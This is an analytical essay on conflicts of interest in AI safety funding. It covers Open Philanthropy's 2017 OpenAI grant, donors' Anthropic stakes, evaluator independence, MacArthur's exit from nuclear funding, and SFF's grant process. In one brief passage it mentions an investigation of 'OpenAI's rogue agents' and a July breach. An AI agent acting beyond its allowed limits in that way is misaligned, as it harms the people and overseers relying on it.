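Open Philanthropy's best-known conflict of interest concerned a grant it approved. In March 2017 it recommended $30 million for OpenAI, then a nonprofit, spread evenly over three years. Good Ventures lists the same amount and term. OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a partnership in which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected this influence to do more good than the money.

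Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela.

These ties affected a central part of the case for the grant. Open Philanthropy wanted to work closely with a leading AI developer, and it considered OpenAI and DeepMind the best candidates "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors". At least two of those advisers worked for OpenAI. Open Philanthropy also had other advisers and consulted safety groups and other AI labs, so it might have reached the same view without the advisers from OpenAI. It correctly predicted that OpenAI could become extraordinarily important, so friendship alone is less likely to explain the choice. Being right about OpenAI's importance doesn't mean the grant made the world safer, and one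 forum commenter in 2026 thought the grant looked fairly terrible in hindsight.

MIRI had some reason to feel unfairly treated. Its October 2017 grant and OpenAI's grant both covered three years, but OpenAI received eight times as much per year. Amodei and Christiano had also helped review MIRI's papers in 2016. But most of the outside reviewers were also unimpressed, and Christiano was relatively optimistic about the work. The review is therefore poor evidence that people with ties to OpenAI held back another applicant.

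The donor, Moskovitz, also had a business connection to OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman, who had invested in Moskovitz's software company, Asana, in 2016, according to an article on Newsio. The disclosure section of the 2017 grant page covers only Karnofsky's relationships. Altman's investment may not have affected the grant, but readers would have needed to know about it to judge for themselves.

Coefficient now generally discourages staff from joining grantees' boards, because a director owes loyalty and confidentiality to the organization. If Karnofsky had learned in a confidential board meeting that OpenAI was neglecting safety, he might have had to keep that secret, even though he would have wanted to use it when deciding whether to fund OpenAI's critics. Coefficient suggests that staff consider attending board meetings as observers or giving detailed feedback instead.

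### The ties to Anthropic

Karnofsky served on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, according to Fortune (2025). By the time he left the board, Dario and Daniela Amodei had left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic, where she is president. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, Karnofsky (2024) announced that he was leaving Open Philanthropy's staff. He wrote that he no longer did much grantmaking and that he thought the organization would benefit from less confusion about his role, especially because of his marriage. He kept his seat on Open Philanthropy's board "at least for the time being". Fortune reported in February 2025 that Anthropic had hired him.

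When a reader of his 2024 post asked whether he might reduce the conflict by selling equity, Karnofsky said his wife had no plans to sell or donate all of hers. He said that it was her decision, that the shares carried important voting rights, and that he couldn't claim to be impartial about a company run by his wife whether she owned shares or not. He's right that selling wouldn't make him impartial, but it would greatly reduce how much money the family could lose from strict regulation. He also wrote that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him, and that almost all the policies he supported would lower the value of the shares if those policies had any effect.

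Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021 and moved the stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. Tuna said this would let the couple put any large return back into philanthropy and "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". The article estimated the stake at $500 million in mid-November 2025. Neither the couple nor their foundation owns a stake in OpenAI.

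More recent estimates of the stake are much less certain. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*, a September 2026 article, cites Forbes as saying that the donated holding was at most 0.8% of Anthropic. A 0.8% stake would have been worth over $7 billion at the company's May valuation. Moskovitz said the shares were "entirely in our foundation" and that he did not benefit from them personally. The foundation's latest available tax filing groups its private investments together without naming Anthropic, so it can't be used to check his statement.

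If Moskovitz is right, he can no longer profit from those shares, but his foundation can. If a new law cut Anthropic's value by 10%, the foundation would lose $50 million on a $500 million stake, or $700 million on a $7 billion stake. The larger loss would roughly equal what the couple gave away in fiscal 2025. A donor who wants to fund malaria nets may care about such a loss almost as much as about losing his own money. Selling the shares would remove this financial interest, but the foundation would give up any later gains.

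Staff can have a conflict even before they join an AI company. Joe Carlsmith led research at Open Philanthropy on how soon advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it could be, which informed the organization's priorities. His last day was at the end of October 2025. He wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he would start at Anthropic in mid-November and help design Claude's character.

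Carlsmith was unusually open about the risks of the move. He needed Anthropic's approval to write about his work there but could otherwise publish freely in his own name. He planned to remain financially comfortable even if he left the company or its shares fell, though he recognized that equity could still distort his incentives. He thought Anthropic was probably good for the world but was less sure than he would like.

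Nothing suggests that he adjusted his research to suit a future employer. But a grantmaker who hopes to work at Anthropic next year has a reason not to push for a grant to one of its harshest critics. Coefficient's policy has a specific question about staff members' former employers, while an employer they hope to join would fall under a general category for other interests. Coefficient could ask staff to report job talks with AI companies and to avoid working on closely related grants until the talks end.

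### Whether critics of AI companies get funded

In November 2024, Muehlhauser rejected the idea that Open Philanthropy's ties to AI companies led it to protect them. He wrote that several grantees regularly criticized leading AI companies in their official communications, as did many senior employees of grantees, and that he thought such criticism was still too rare. He also said that organizations his team had directed money to often supported policies that nearly all the leading companies opposed. He considered the companies' safety and security precautions inadequate.

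Some readers doubted this, so he posted examples collected by a colleague and called them a convenience sample. Habryka questioned several of them. Two were journalists at Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox, and Muehlhauser conceded that Open Philanthropy had never funded it. Another was a researcher at the Alignment Research Center. Open Philanthropy had funded the center before and was willing to again, so that example was partly fair. Habryka didn't challenge the rest.

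The corrected list still shows that people could criticize AI companies and get Open Philanthropy's money. It would be more persuasive if it separated official reports from personal posts, because a researcher who complains about OpenAI on social media puts their organization's funding at less risk than a director who makes such criticism the organization's main work.

The Center for AI Policy, which wanted binding rules on AI companies, may be an example of a critic that was refused funding. But none of the replies its director published mentioned ties to a company, and four other funders also turned the center down, so Moskovitz's Anthropic shares can't be the whole explanation. A funder may also doubt a critic's strategy.

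Moskovitz's $10 million gift to MIRI in early 2026 is the best evidence against the conflict-of-interest charge. If MIRI's campaign against superintelligence succeeded, Anthropic's shares would probably lose much of their value. But the gift was personal, so it isn't evidence of how Coefficient's staff treat critics who apply for grants.

Habryka made a different accusation in the same discussion, guessing that public criticism of Moskovitz or Good Ventures could hurt a group's chances of getting funded, and that criticism of Open Philanthropy mattered much less. A funder could resent being criticized even if it were willing to fund criticism of Anthropic.

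### A better test than two lists

Lists of funded and rejected critics can't settle whether a funder is biased. Suppose a funder approves 5% of applicants who criticize AI companies and 10% of other, equally good applicants. If 200 critics apply, it funds 10, and a list of those grants may be enough to make it look fair. It rejects the other 190, but an unbiased funder would have rejected 180, so bias doesn't explain most of the rejections.

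In a proper test of whether Coefficient treats critics worse than other applicants, outside reviewers would score proposals without knowing who wrote them or whether Coefficient had funded them. Researchers would then compare critics with other applicants who had similar scores and requested similar amounts for similar work. The comparison should cover grant size and waiting time as well as approval, because a funder can leave a critic short of money by making small, slow grants.

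It should also separate Anthropic's critics from OpenAI's, since the couple have a financial interest in only one of the two companies. If that interest affects grant decisions, Anthropic's critics should have less success getting grants than OpenAI's. Both groups should do about equally badly if staff just dislike confrontational organizations. A difference wouldn't prove a financial motive, because staff might sincerely think that Anthropic is more careful than OpenAI and that criticizing it does less good, or they might have more friends there.

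Only Coefficient has the rejected applications needed for this test. Outsiders could try a simpler one by comparing what grantees published about each company before and after their first large grant. If grantees became less critical of Anthropic but not of OpenAI, that would be a warning sign. The comparison might also detect groups that censor themselves.

### Evaluators that refuse tied money

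An evaluator depends above all on people believing its results, so it has a good reason to turn down a donor who would gain from favorable ones. According to Habryka, METR, an evaluator that also reviews AI companies' risk reports, had avoided Open Philanthropy's money because of such conflicts, and he thought the Alignment Research Center had done the same for a while. Muehlhauser wrote that some organizations may prefer funders without Open Philanthropy's connections to AI companies or particular grantees.

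METR has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of the leading ones. The rule on employees used to be looser. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that it was open to donations from employees who weren't senior decision-makers, as long as their money made up less than half of its funding.

METR uses a large amount of free access to AI companies' models. This saves METR money, but the companies could withdraw that access. Paying full price would only partly remove this dependence, because METR's assessments of a company also require cooperation that no donor can buy. For example, under a September 2026 agreement, Anthropic is giving METR eight weeks of access to employees and internal transcripts.

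That month a writer on X accused Moskovitz of using money from his Anthropic stake to support METR, and said METR then gave Anthropic suspiciously kind reviews. Protos reported the claim without verifying it. METR does not name Good Ventures or Coefficient among its supporters, though it says it has many besides those it names. Some of Moskovitz's money could have reached METR indirectly, because METR receives grants recommended by SFF and he helped fund SFF's main round in 2026.

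Other Anthropic investors besides Moskovitz may also have links to METR. Neuron Makers, an online account of the AI industry, reports that Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round and that Eric Schmidt was another backer. Tallinn is SFF's main donor, and Schmidt Sciences is among METR's named supporters. Even if METR takes no money from AI companies, it can still depend partly on people who have invested in a company it assesses. If those investors still hold their shares, METR could disclose that in its reports on Anthropic.

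In May 2026, METR criticized a section of an Anthropic risk report that relied on a staff survey (METR, 2026). It thought the survey was weak evidence about overall risk and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative answer. This is only one review, but it shows that METR doesn't simply approve what Anthropic gives it.

METR can be selective about its funders because it had announced $71 million in new commitments over six months, according to Protos. A new auditor with three employees may have to accept money from funders with ties to AI companies or close. The Next Web reported in *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* that Redwood Research, one of the groups that investigated OpenAI's July breach, relied on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. That grant raises less concern than it would if Redwood were investigating Anthropic,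 because the couple who fund Coefficient own no stake in OpenAI.

### When the donor works for the company

The OpenAI Foundation has a more direct conflict because it owns a large stake in OpenAI, and an OpenAI co-founder runs the team behind its AI safety grants. If it funds an evaluator that finds a serious flaw in an OpenAI model, the foundation may lose far more on its shares than it spent on the grant. Recusal can't fix this because the foundation itself has the financial interest. The foundation could instead give a fixed sum to an independent panel and waive any right to choose the grantees or take the money back.

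Anthropic has announced a Public Benefit Fund that will receive 5% of its shares. It plans to use a limited liability company for the fund instead of a nonprofit foundation. Steven Dean, a law professor at Boston University, told Marketplace in *Anthropic and Elon Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?* (2026) that such a company doesn't have to give anything away and that Anthropic could later take all the money back. An organization that criticizes Anthropic would therefore be unwise to rely on the fund for its budget.

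People also disagree about whether AI companies should fund research into their own effects. In June 2026, Anthropic announced $200 million to help workers displaced by AI, starting with studies of the problem. One critic told Fortune (2026) that governments need to do their own research on AI's benefits and harms rather than leave it to the companies. Company-funded studies can be honest, but the company may still choose which questions they address.

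Individual employees have a smaller version of the same problem. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity, and many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Until then, every rise in the share price increases what they will be able to donate. If an employee later sells the shares and puts the cash in a donor-advised fund, the good that money can do no longer depends on the company's success. But the employee still has colleagues there, and probably a salary and more shares.

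Some of this money may go through Coefficient, which Smith calls a favorite of Anthropic executives. Berger told Smith that "you don't necessarily want" companies regulating themselves. An intermediary could protect grantees if it pooled money from many donors and didn't let any of them reject individual groups. It would protect them much less if each Anthropic donor kept a veto like the one Good Ventures has.

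Anthropic's critics also need to ask where a new donor's money came from. METR's other named supporters include the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts and Britain's AI Security Institute, none of which got its money by founding or working at an AI company.

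## Controversy and exits at mainstream foundations

Foundations such as Packard and Pew were making grants decades before any AI safety groups existed, and how they have treated controversial grantees and ended programs gives a rough standard for judging Good Ventures. The famous cases are a biased sample, because a foundation that quietly stands by a grantee through a controversy rarely makes the news. They are better evidence of what happens when pressure works than of how often it works.

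### When outsiders object to a grantee

The Rockefeller Foundation began supporting Alfred Kinsey's research on human sexual behavior in 1941, through a committee of the National Research Council. His 1953 book on women caused an uproar while a congressional committee led by Carroll Reece was investigating tax-exempt foundations. In 1954 the foundation, then under Dean Rusk, ended its support, saying that Kinsey could now get money elsewhere. His institute at Indiana University survived, but he was still looking for money when he died in 1956, so a foundation that withdraws may be wrong to assume that other donors will replace it.

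Controversy over the Ford Foundation's grants in the late 1960s helped bring about new legal limits on all private foundations. In 1967 Ford paid for voter registration by a civil rights group in Cleveland, shortly before the city elected Carl Stokes as its first Black mayor. It also backed an experiment in community control of schools in Brooklyn that ended in citywide teachers' strikes, and gave travel and study grants to former aides of Robert Kennedy after his assassination. Members of Congress questioned Ford's president, McGeorge Bundy, in early 1969. The Tax Reform Act passed that year included the restrictions on lobbying grants that still apply to Good Ventures. Congress was also angry about wealthy families using foundations as tax shelters, so Ford's grants weren't the only cause, but they are still the best precedent for the fear that one funder's choices can hurt uninvolved funders.

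In 2003, the Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported that Ford Foundation money had gone to Palestinian groups involved in attacks on Israel at a United Nations conference on racism. Members of Congress took up the issue. Ford ended its support for one of the groups and required all grant recipients to agree not to promote violence, terrorism, bigotry or the destruction of any state. Several leading universities objected that the wording threatened free speech on campus, and the American Civil Liberties Union turned down more than $1 million from Ford and the Rockefeller Foundation over similar terms.

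Moskovitz's worry that published limits invite arguments has some support here. But the grantees at least knew what Ford was asking them to accept and could refuse it openly.

Dropping a grantee can also cause more trouble than keeping it. In January 2012, news broke that Susan G. Komen, a breast cancer charity, would stop its grants to Planned Parenthood, which had received about $680,000 the year before, mostly for breast exams. Anti-abortion groups had pressed Komen for years to end the grants. Komen cited a new rule against funding organizations under government investigation, and a Republican congressman had recently opened one into Planned Parenthood. Komen reversed the decision within days. By then Planned Parenthood had raised about $3 million from angry supporters, and Komen's own donations fell sharply over the following year. Good Ventures doesn't raise money from the public as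 Komen does, so it couldn't lose donations this way.

In the most recent case, The New York Times reported in August 2025 that the Gates Foundation had stopped giving through nonprofit funds managed by Arabella Advisors, a consulting firm that Republicans had long attacked for its ties to Democratic causes. The foundation called this a business decision and said it wanted to work more directly with its partners. That may well be true, but a foundation giving in to political pressure could have said the same thing. Arabella wound down within months, and a new company took over its services to the funds.

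### Why MacArthur left nuclear security

The closest parallel to Good Ventures' exits is the MacArthur Foundation's exit from the nuclear field, which involved no scandal. In February 2021 the foundation, one of the largest in the United States, told its grantees that it would stop funding work to reduce the danger of nuclear weapons. It had funded such work since the 1980s. The foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* puts its support at $460 million over three decades, followed by $100 million between 2015 and 2020 and a final $30 million.

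Alexandra Toma, who ran an association of peace and security funders, calculated in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (2022) that private donors gave about $47 million a year for nuclear issues, including about $15 million from MacArthur. That is 32% of the total, and the other donors would have had to give 47% more to replace it. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* puts MacArthur's giving higher, at around $20 million a year. By either estimate, nuclear groups depended less on MacArthur than many AI safety groups do on Good Ventures, and they had a second large funder in the Carnegie Corporation of New York.

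From 2015 nuclear work was one of MacArthur's "Big Bets", a set of time-limited programs with very ambitious goals. This one aimed to end the production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium that could be used in weapons, and to eliminate existing stockpiles. The plan had three steps:

1. Grantees would develop policy proposals, build relationships with officials and keep rival governments talking.
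2. This would help stabilize the system of treaties and norms that restrains nuclear weapons by 2025.
3. A stable system would make it possible to negotiate a global agreement on weapons-usable material by 2030.

MacArthur hired the consulting firm ORS Impact to check whether the plan was working. According to the foundation, the evaluators had to judge whether there was momentum toward the two goals with target dates, whether the plan's reasoning was sound, and whether world events still left openings within the time limit. *Nuclear Challenges* (Gienapp, Chew and colleagues, 2020) covers 228 grants to 88 organizations, worth $100.8 million.

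The evaluators found good evidence for the first step. Grantees' research had reached congressional staff and government departments, and had contributed to some decisions, such as closing a plutonium facility in South Carolina and funding a study of whether U.S. naval submarines could run on uranium unsuited to weapons. The plan failed at the second step. The United States had withdrawn from three major agreements since 2018, and the evaluators thought the treaty system was considerably weaker than when the program began. They described most of the gains as "palliative", meaning that they slowed a decline without reversing it, and saw no "clear line of sight" to the goals for 2025 or 2030.

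In *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity*, MacArthur staff members Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater wrote that the foundation left because they couldn't see the program reaching its goals within its time limit.

That is a good reason to abandon the goal, but it doesn't explain why MacArthur left the field. The evaluators never recommended leaving. They wrote that the 2025 goal was out of reach unless conditions improved and MacArthur changed its plan and its grants, and they listed opportunities it could still pursue, including Japan's excess plutonium and rules for new types of reactor. They also noted that after Donald Trump's election in 2016, MacArthur had spent more on protecting the treaty system but made no significant changes to its approach. MacArthur could have replaced its very ambitious target with a more modest one. *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025) likewise criticizes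 MacArthur for closing the program rather than publicly adjusting its objectives.

In Inside Philanthropy's later article *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down*, the head of the Arms Control Association, a longtime grantee, said the timetable had been unrealistic from the start, because people had been trying to end the production of these materials since the 1960s. In the same article, MacArthur's president, John Palfrey, defended ending programs in general. He argued that a foundation that never ends any can't change with the times or take on new grantees.

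Palfrey had become president in 2019, and Emma Belcher, who had led the nuclear program, left in 2020 to run Ploughshares Fund, a smaller nuclear funder. MacArthur therefore made its decision with a new president and without the person best placed to argue against it. Some people in the field believe this turnover mattered more than the evaluation. They can't prove it, but it would explain why MacArthur ended all its nuclear grants after a critical report on one strategy. At Open Philanthropy, by contrast, many of the staff who disagreed with Good Ventures' exits were still in their jobs.

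### What three years of notice achieved

MacArthur staff emailed grantees about the departure, held calls with them over the following weeks and gave them about three years to prepare. They also offered fundraising help and talked to other donors about the funding gaps. The news still came as a surprise. The Big Bets were supposed to end at some point, but MacArthur closed this one earlier than planned.

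The MacArthur Foundation called its last round of nuclear grants a capstone and divided most of the money among four purposes. The figures and ratings below come from its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024).

| Purpose | Amount | Grantees | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible support for established organizations | $12.8M | 10 | Good |
| Bringing new people and groups into the field | $5.5M | 13 | Mixed |
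| Research that questions nuclear deterrence | $4.3M | 5 | Some |
| Limiting the security risks of more nuclear power | $3.1M | 5 | Some |

Only the first row resembles an exit grant. Ten organizations shared that money, which was half of the table's total, although the program had funded 88. Chang and her colleagues wrote that MacArthur also gave transitional grants for work left over from the Big Bet, but they didn't say how many groups received them.

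The other half paid for new work that would soon need a new funder. MacArthur hoped that a more diverse field would win more policy debates and attract more donors. But bringing people into a field while its largest funder leaves is risky for them. Some grantees told the evaluators that women and people of color who had recently joined were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions.

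The "good" rating in the first row is generous. All ten organizations tried to raise money, but fewer than half found any replacement for MacArthur's grants during the capstone. Most worried about whether they could continue as before, and a couple thought their organization or the field was in crisis. Nearly all still thanked MacArthur for its flexible support. They may have been more polite because the evaluators worked for MacArthur, but grantees had also said similar things to journalists.

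Not every group was in danger. John Tierney, who led the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, wrote to supporters "with considerable urgency" when the news became public (Tierney (2021), in *‘A big blow’*). He later told Inside Philanthropy that the center was very stable and would adjust. Groups that have just lost a funder have good reason to sound alarmed because they need new donations, so outsiders should wait a year or two before judging how much damage an exit did.

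Flexible grants helped some groups plan ahead. Chang and her colleagues mention one that used a multiyear grant to attract matching funds from an individual donor, and another that proposed to use its last award to endow a permanent fellowship. A grant restricted to one project would have made either much harder.

### The field after MacArthur

In June 2022 Toma expected a shortfall of only about $5 million a year once the capstone ended, because Longview Philanthropy planned to give around $10 million a year to nuclear work. Much of that money was to come from FTX's charitable fund, which collapsed five months later. Longview had only about $500,000 to spend on nuclear policy in 2023. Open Philanthropy didn't fill the gap either, since it had just raised its funding bar and was concentrating on AI and biosecurity.

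Funding recovered somewhat in April 2025, when the Carnegie Corporation announced a joint fund of $10.2 million over two years with Longview, Founders Pledge and PAX sapiens, according to Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025). Persbo and Seyle say each member decides for itself which applications to support and can get matching money for them. The fund provides about $5 million a year, roughly a third of what Toma thought MacArthur had been giving. Carnegie might have spent some of that money on nuclear work anyway.

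The fund received nearly 500 applications in its first round. Its members considered more than $68 million in proposals promising and awarded $5.4 million, or about 8% of that amount (Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*). Axios had reported that grants would probably be at least $500,000 each. If the members kept to that minimum, at most ten applicants, or about one in 50, received grants. The funders held a second call in May 2026.

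Muehlhauser described a shortage of staff at Coefficient, but the nuclear funders had already found promising projects and couldn't pay for them.

The exit coincided with a bad period for arms control. The last major treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals has expired, and no successor is under negotiation. MacArthur's grants probably wouldn't have saved the treaty, since the 2020 evaluators thought grantees had little influence over presidents. But the field lost experienced people when governments might have needed their ideas.

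Other foundations left the field before MacArthur. The number of foundations making grants in international security fell from 75 in 1984 to 25 in 1994, according to a MacArthur vice president quoted by Persbo and Seyle. The Ford Foundation and the W. Alton Jones Foundation left in the following decade, and the Hewlett Foundation ran a nuclear program for seven years before making its last grants in 2014. Each exit made the remaining groups more dependent on the foundations that stayed. AI safety hasn't yet gone through a similar series of exits, because its funding has mostly grown.

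Toma thought some good could come of the shock. She wrote that funders can keep a weak organization on "life-support" for years out of habit, pride or friendship, and that some nuclear groups should consider merging or closing. That's fair, but an exit doesn't reliably close the weakest groups. It hurts those with the fewest other donors, and Toma's map of the field showed that MacArthur had supported several of these. A group can lack other donors because its work is poor, or because it does something valuable that nobody else wants to pay for.

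### How cautious foundations were in 2025

MacArthur announced its exit in a fairly quiet year for American foundations. But in 2025 the Trump administration's orders and budget cuts hit many nonprofits, and foundation leaders began to fear for their own institutions. That autumn the Center for Effective Philanthropy (CEP), a nonprofit that studies foundations, invited 763 U.S. foundations that give at least $5 million a year to take a survey, and 227 responded. CEP also interviewed the leaders of 31 foundations (*Foundation Governance Today*, 2026). About 61% of the foundations in the survey were private, like Good Ventures, and 35% were community foundations, which raise money from many local donors (*Mounting Pressure*, 2025).

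Foundation leaders feared trouble much more often than they had experienced it. CEP's *A Sector in Crisis* (2026) reports these answers:

| Answer | Share of foundation leaders |
|---|---|
| Most concerned about legal risks, among others | 46% |
| Most concerned about reputational risks, among others | 35% |
| Most concerned that government action could force the foundation to close, among others | 14% |
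| Had experienced backlash or opposition to the foundation's mission | 11% |
| Saw a significant risk to the foundation's freedom to operate | 9% |

Worry about reputation was therefore about three times as common as actual backlash. The worry may still have been justified. Some foundations may have avoided backlash because they were careful, and the backlash question was about a foundation's own mission, so it could miss attacks on a grantee.

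Nearly two thirds of the foundations responded with emergency grants, 42% increased unrestricted grants and 30% spent more than they had planned. Speaking as a group is safer for each foundation than speaking alone, and more than 100 also signed an open letter defending their freedom to give, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Nonprofits and the Trump Agenda*.

Those totals can hide grants that foundations quietly stopped making. CEP's *Guarding Against Complacency in the Face of Existential Threats* relays accounts from demoralized foundation employees that caution had in some cases moved money away from climate work, racial equity and particular nonprofits. The accounts are secondhand, and the article doesn't say how many people gave them. But they are the closest thing to direct evidence that some groups lost grants that year because of fear, which the survey didn't cover.

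These foundations have a tension between boards and staff much like the one between donors and staff at Good Ventures. One in five of the leaders surveyed thought their board's tolerance for risk had to change for the foundation to do more good. One described managing "people who fear personal risk" alongside others who refused to give in to demands nobody had yet made. CEP surveyed the leaders and not the boards, so board members had no chance to explain themselves. Of the leaders interviewed, 84% were broadly positive about their boards. About a quarter said their board's trust in the staff had helped them during the crisis, and some said it let them act quickly.

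CEP also collected data on how many groups change their behavior out of caution, which the argument about Good Ventures' chilling effect lacks. Of 397 nonprofits, 40% had changed how they publicly describe their work because of the political climate, and 15% had moved their programs away from certain areas. They were reacting to the government, which has far more power over them than any donor. But many had presumably made these changes before anyone punished them, as Habryka says grantees do around a dominant funder.

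These figures come only from organizations that responded, and 70% of the invited foundations didn't. Cautious leaders may have been less willing to answer questions about politics, even anonymously, in which case the survey understates their fear.

### What a responsible exit looks like

After the capstone, MacArthur's staff advised funders that are ending a program to plan the end from the beginning, communicate it unambiguously, involve people in the field more deeply in grant decisions, and keep coordinating with the remaining funders.

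The first lesson had already come up at Hewlett. ORS Impact, which later evaluated MacArthur's program, noted that Hewlett had always meant its nuclear program to be temporary but hadn't set an end date at the outset (ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation’s Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015)). MacArthur then made a similar mistake with many of the same organizations. A funder may avoid naming a date because it hopes to stay or doesn't want to upset anyone yet. Either way, grantees will hire people on the assumption that the money will continue.

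The nuclear exits suggest that a funder should tell grantees as soon as it has decided to leave, give those that depend on it heavily at least two or three years, let them spend the last grant as they like, and introduce them to other donors. More than half of the established nuclear groups found no replacement money within three years, so a shorter period is hard to defend in a field with few funders. Wild Animal Initiative got about two years from Good Ventures, and some other groups got less.

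Under this standard, a foundation should also explain its exit plainly. MacArthur did well on this by publishing an unflattering evaluation of its own program, even if the evaluation didn't fully explain the decision. Good Ventures published neither an evaluation nor a list of the areas it was leaving.

It is harder for a funder to be open about its reasons when they concern a grantee's conduct. If a large funder announces that it finds a group embarrassing, other donors may drop the group too, and the announcement becomes news. The funder can avoid this by explaining the decision to the group privately and letting it choose whom to tell. The funder should also be willing to confirm the reason to any other donor the group names. The group can then argue its case, and a donor who doesn't share the objection can fund the group instead. The Rockefeller Foundation's explanation to Kinsey would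 not have helped other donors decide, because it didn't make clear whether the foundation doubted his research or was just tired of the controversy.

### Older foundations and AI safety groups

Some people in AI safety suspect that mainstream foundations avoid their groups because of the field's links to effective altruism. There is very little evidence either way. CEP's published results include nothing about effective altruism, and no large foundation seems to have said publicly that it refused an AI safety group for this reason.

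The known evidence counts against a general boycott. METR lists Packard and Pew among its supporters. In nuclear security, Carnegie chose to share a fund with Longview and Founders Pledge, which both have roots in effective altruism. The fund's subjects include the effect of AI on nuclear weapons. Carl Robichaud, who leads Longview's nuclear program, used to run Carnegie's. Before the fund existed, Toma wrote that established nuclear funders had welcomed Longview "with open arms" and would do the same for other newcomers.

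These examples have limits. A foundation may be happy to work with effective altruist donors but less keen to fund a group that effective altruists founded. Nuclear weapons are also a familiar subject for an old foundation, while the possibility that AI could escape human control is not. METR may also be unusually easy to support because it takes no money from AI companies.

Carnegie announced the joint fund in April 2025, more than a year before the White House memo attacking effective altruism. A foundation's lawyers could now reasonably ask whether a grant to a group with ties to effective altruism would attract government attention. With 46% of foundation leaders already concerned about legal risks, some would probably decline to make the grant rather than take the risk.

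There are simpler explanations for why most old foundations fund little AI safety work. Many have no one on staff who can judge it, and every new program takes money from an existing one. They may also disagree with the field about what matters. MacArthur's evaluators found a similar problem when grantees tried to interest environmental funders in making nuclear power safer. Many of them opposed nuclear power itself, so a better proposal or a more respectable applicant wouldn't have persuaded them. A foundation concerned with jobs or civil rights may turn down an AI safety group for the same kind of reason, and in that case hiding the group's links to effective altruism wouldn't help.

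## The gaps left for other donors

Older foundations fund little AI safety work, so the groups that Good Ventures turned away mostly had to ask a few newer donors. In December 2024, Todd guessed that Good Ventures provided more than half of philanthropic AI safety funding, but that the excluded groups could reach only about 25% of the total.

The two numbers are not quite consistent. If Good Ventures supplied a little over half of the money, a group it excluded should still have been able to approach donors who held nearly half, not a quarter. Either Good Ventures' share was well above half, or many other donors were also unavailable, perhaps because they took the same advice or had their own restrictions.

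### What a higher bar does

Todd also guessed that these groups faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in SFF's 2024 round. The table shows what this would mean for five invented projects that each need $1 million. A project scores 1 if it does as much good per dollar as the weakest grant made to groups that don't face the higher bar.

| Project | Good per dollar | Normal bar | Bar × 1.5 | Bar × 2 | Bar × 3 |
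|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5 | Funded | Funded | Funded | Funded |
| B | 2.5 | Funded | Funded | Funded | No |
| C | 1.8 | Funded | Funded | No | No |
| D | 1.4 | Funded | No | No | No |
| E | 1.1 | Funded | No | No | No |

If the bar doubles, only A and B get money. C gets nothing, although $1 million would do 1.8 times as much good there as in a grant made elsewhere at the normal bar. A donor who notices C can fund it and do that extra good. The width of Todd's range matters a lot here, because two projects lose their money to the handicap at the low end and four at the high end.

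Project A survives in every column. The losses fall on decent projects further down the list and on the later parts of a good group's budget, so the survival of the best-known excluded groups is poor evidence that the exclusion did no harm. SFF gave $250,000 to SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and Todd would have been happy to see it get $1 million. SecureBio wasn't in a category that Good Ventures had dropped, so some of the shortage was unrelated to the exits.

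### SFF as the second chance

SFF can fund groups that divide opinion because each of its recommenders directs some of the money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) calls its method the S-process, short for simulation process. Each recommender estimates how much good the next dollar would do at each applicant, and this value normally falls as the applicant gets more. Software then cycles through the recommenders, each time allocating some of that person's money to the applicant they currently value most.

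Suppose a recommender values the first $100,000 for group A at 10 points, the next $100,000 for A at 4, and the first $100,000 for group B at 6. With $200,000 to direct, the recommender gives $100,000 to each group. With $300,000, the recommender also gives A its second $100,000. The funder, usually Tallinn, sees the likely results before deciding how much money each recommender should direct.

One enthusiastic recommender can therefore get a group funded even if the others are lukewarm. SFF's managers can still intervene, as they did with Wentworth, but one doubtful person can stop a grant at fewer points in SFF's process than in Coefficient's.

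The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has gone over its planned budget three years in a row. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) gives the plan for 2025. The plan for 2026 comes from *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (Shapira, 2026), an appeal for applicants by one of that year's recommenders.

| Round | Planned | Recommended | Above the top of the plan |
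|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $5M–$15M | $19M | 29% |
| 2025 | $10M–$20M | $34M | 72% |
| 2026 | $20M–$40M | $63M | 58% |

Better applications may be one reason. Zvi Mowshowitz, a recommender, recalled in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025) that he struggled to find worthy applicants in 2021 but found plenty in 2024, and that many in 2025 were outgrowing what the round could support. But Tallinn has also become richer. Shapira describes him as one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, and a donor whose shares have soared may spend more whether or not the applications have improved.

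Moskovitz's $29 million accounts for all of SFF's growth in 2026, since the remaining $34 million equals the 2025 total. A group that Moskovitz won't fund may therefore have had no more SFF money available to it than the year before. It may still have gained indirectly if his money paid for grants that Tallinn would otherwise have made, leaving Tallinn more to spend on other groups.

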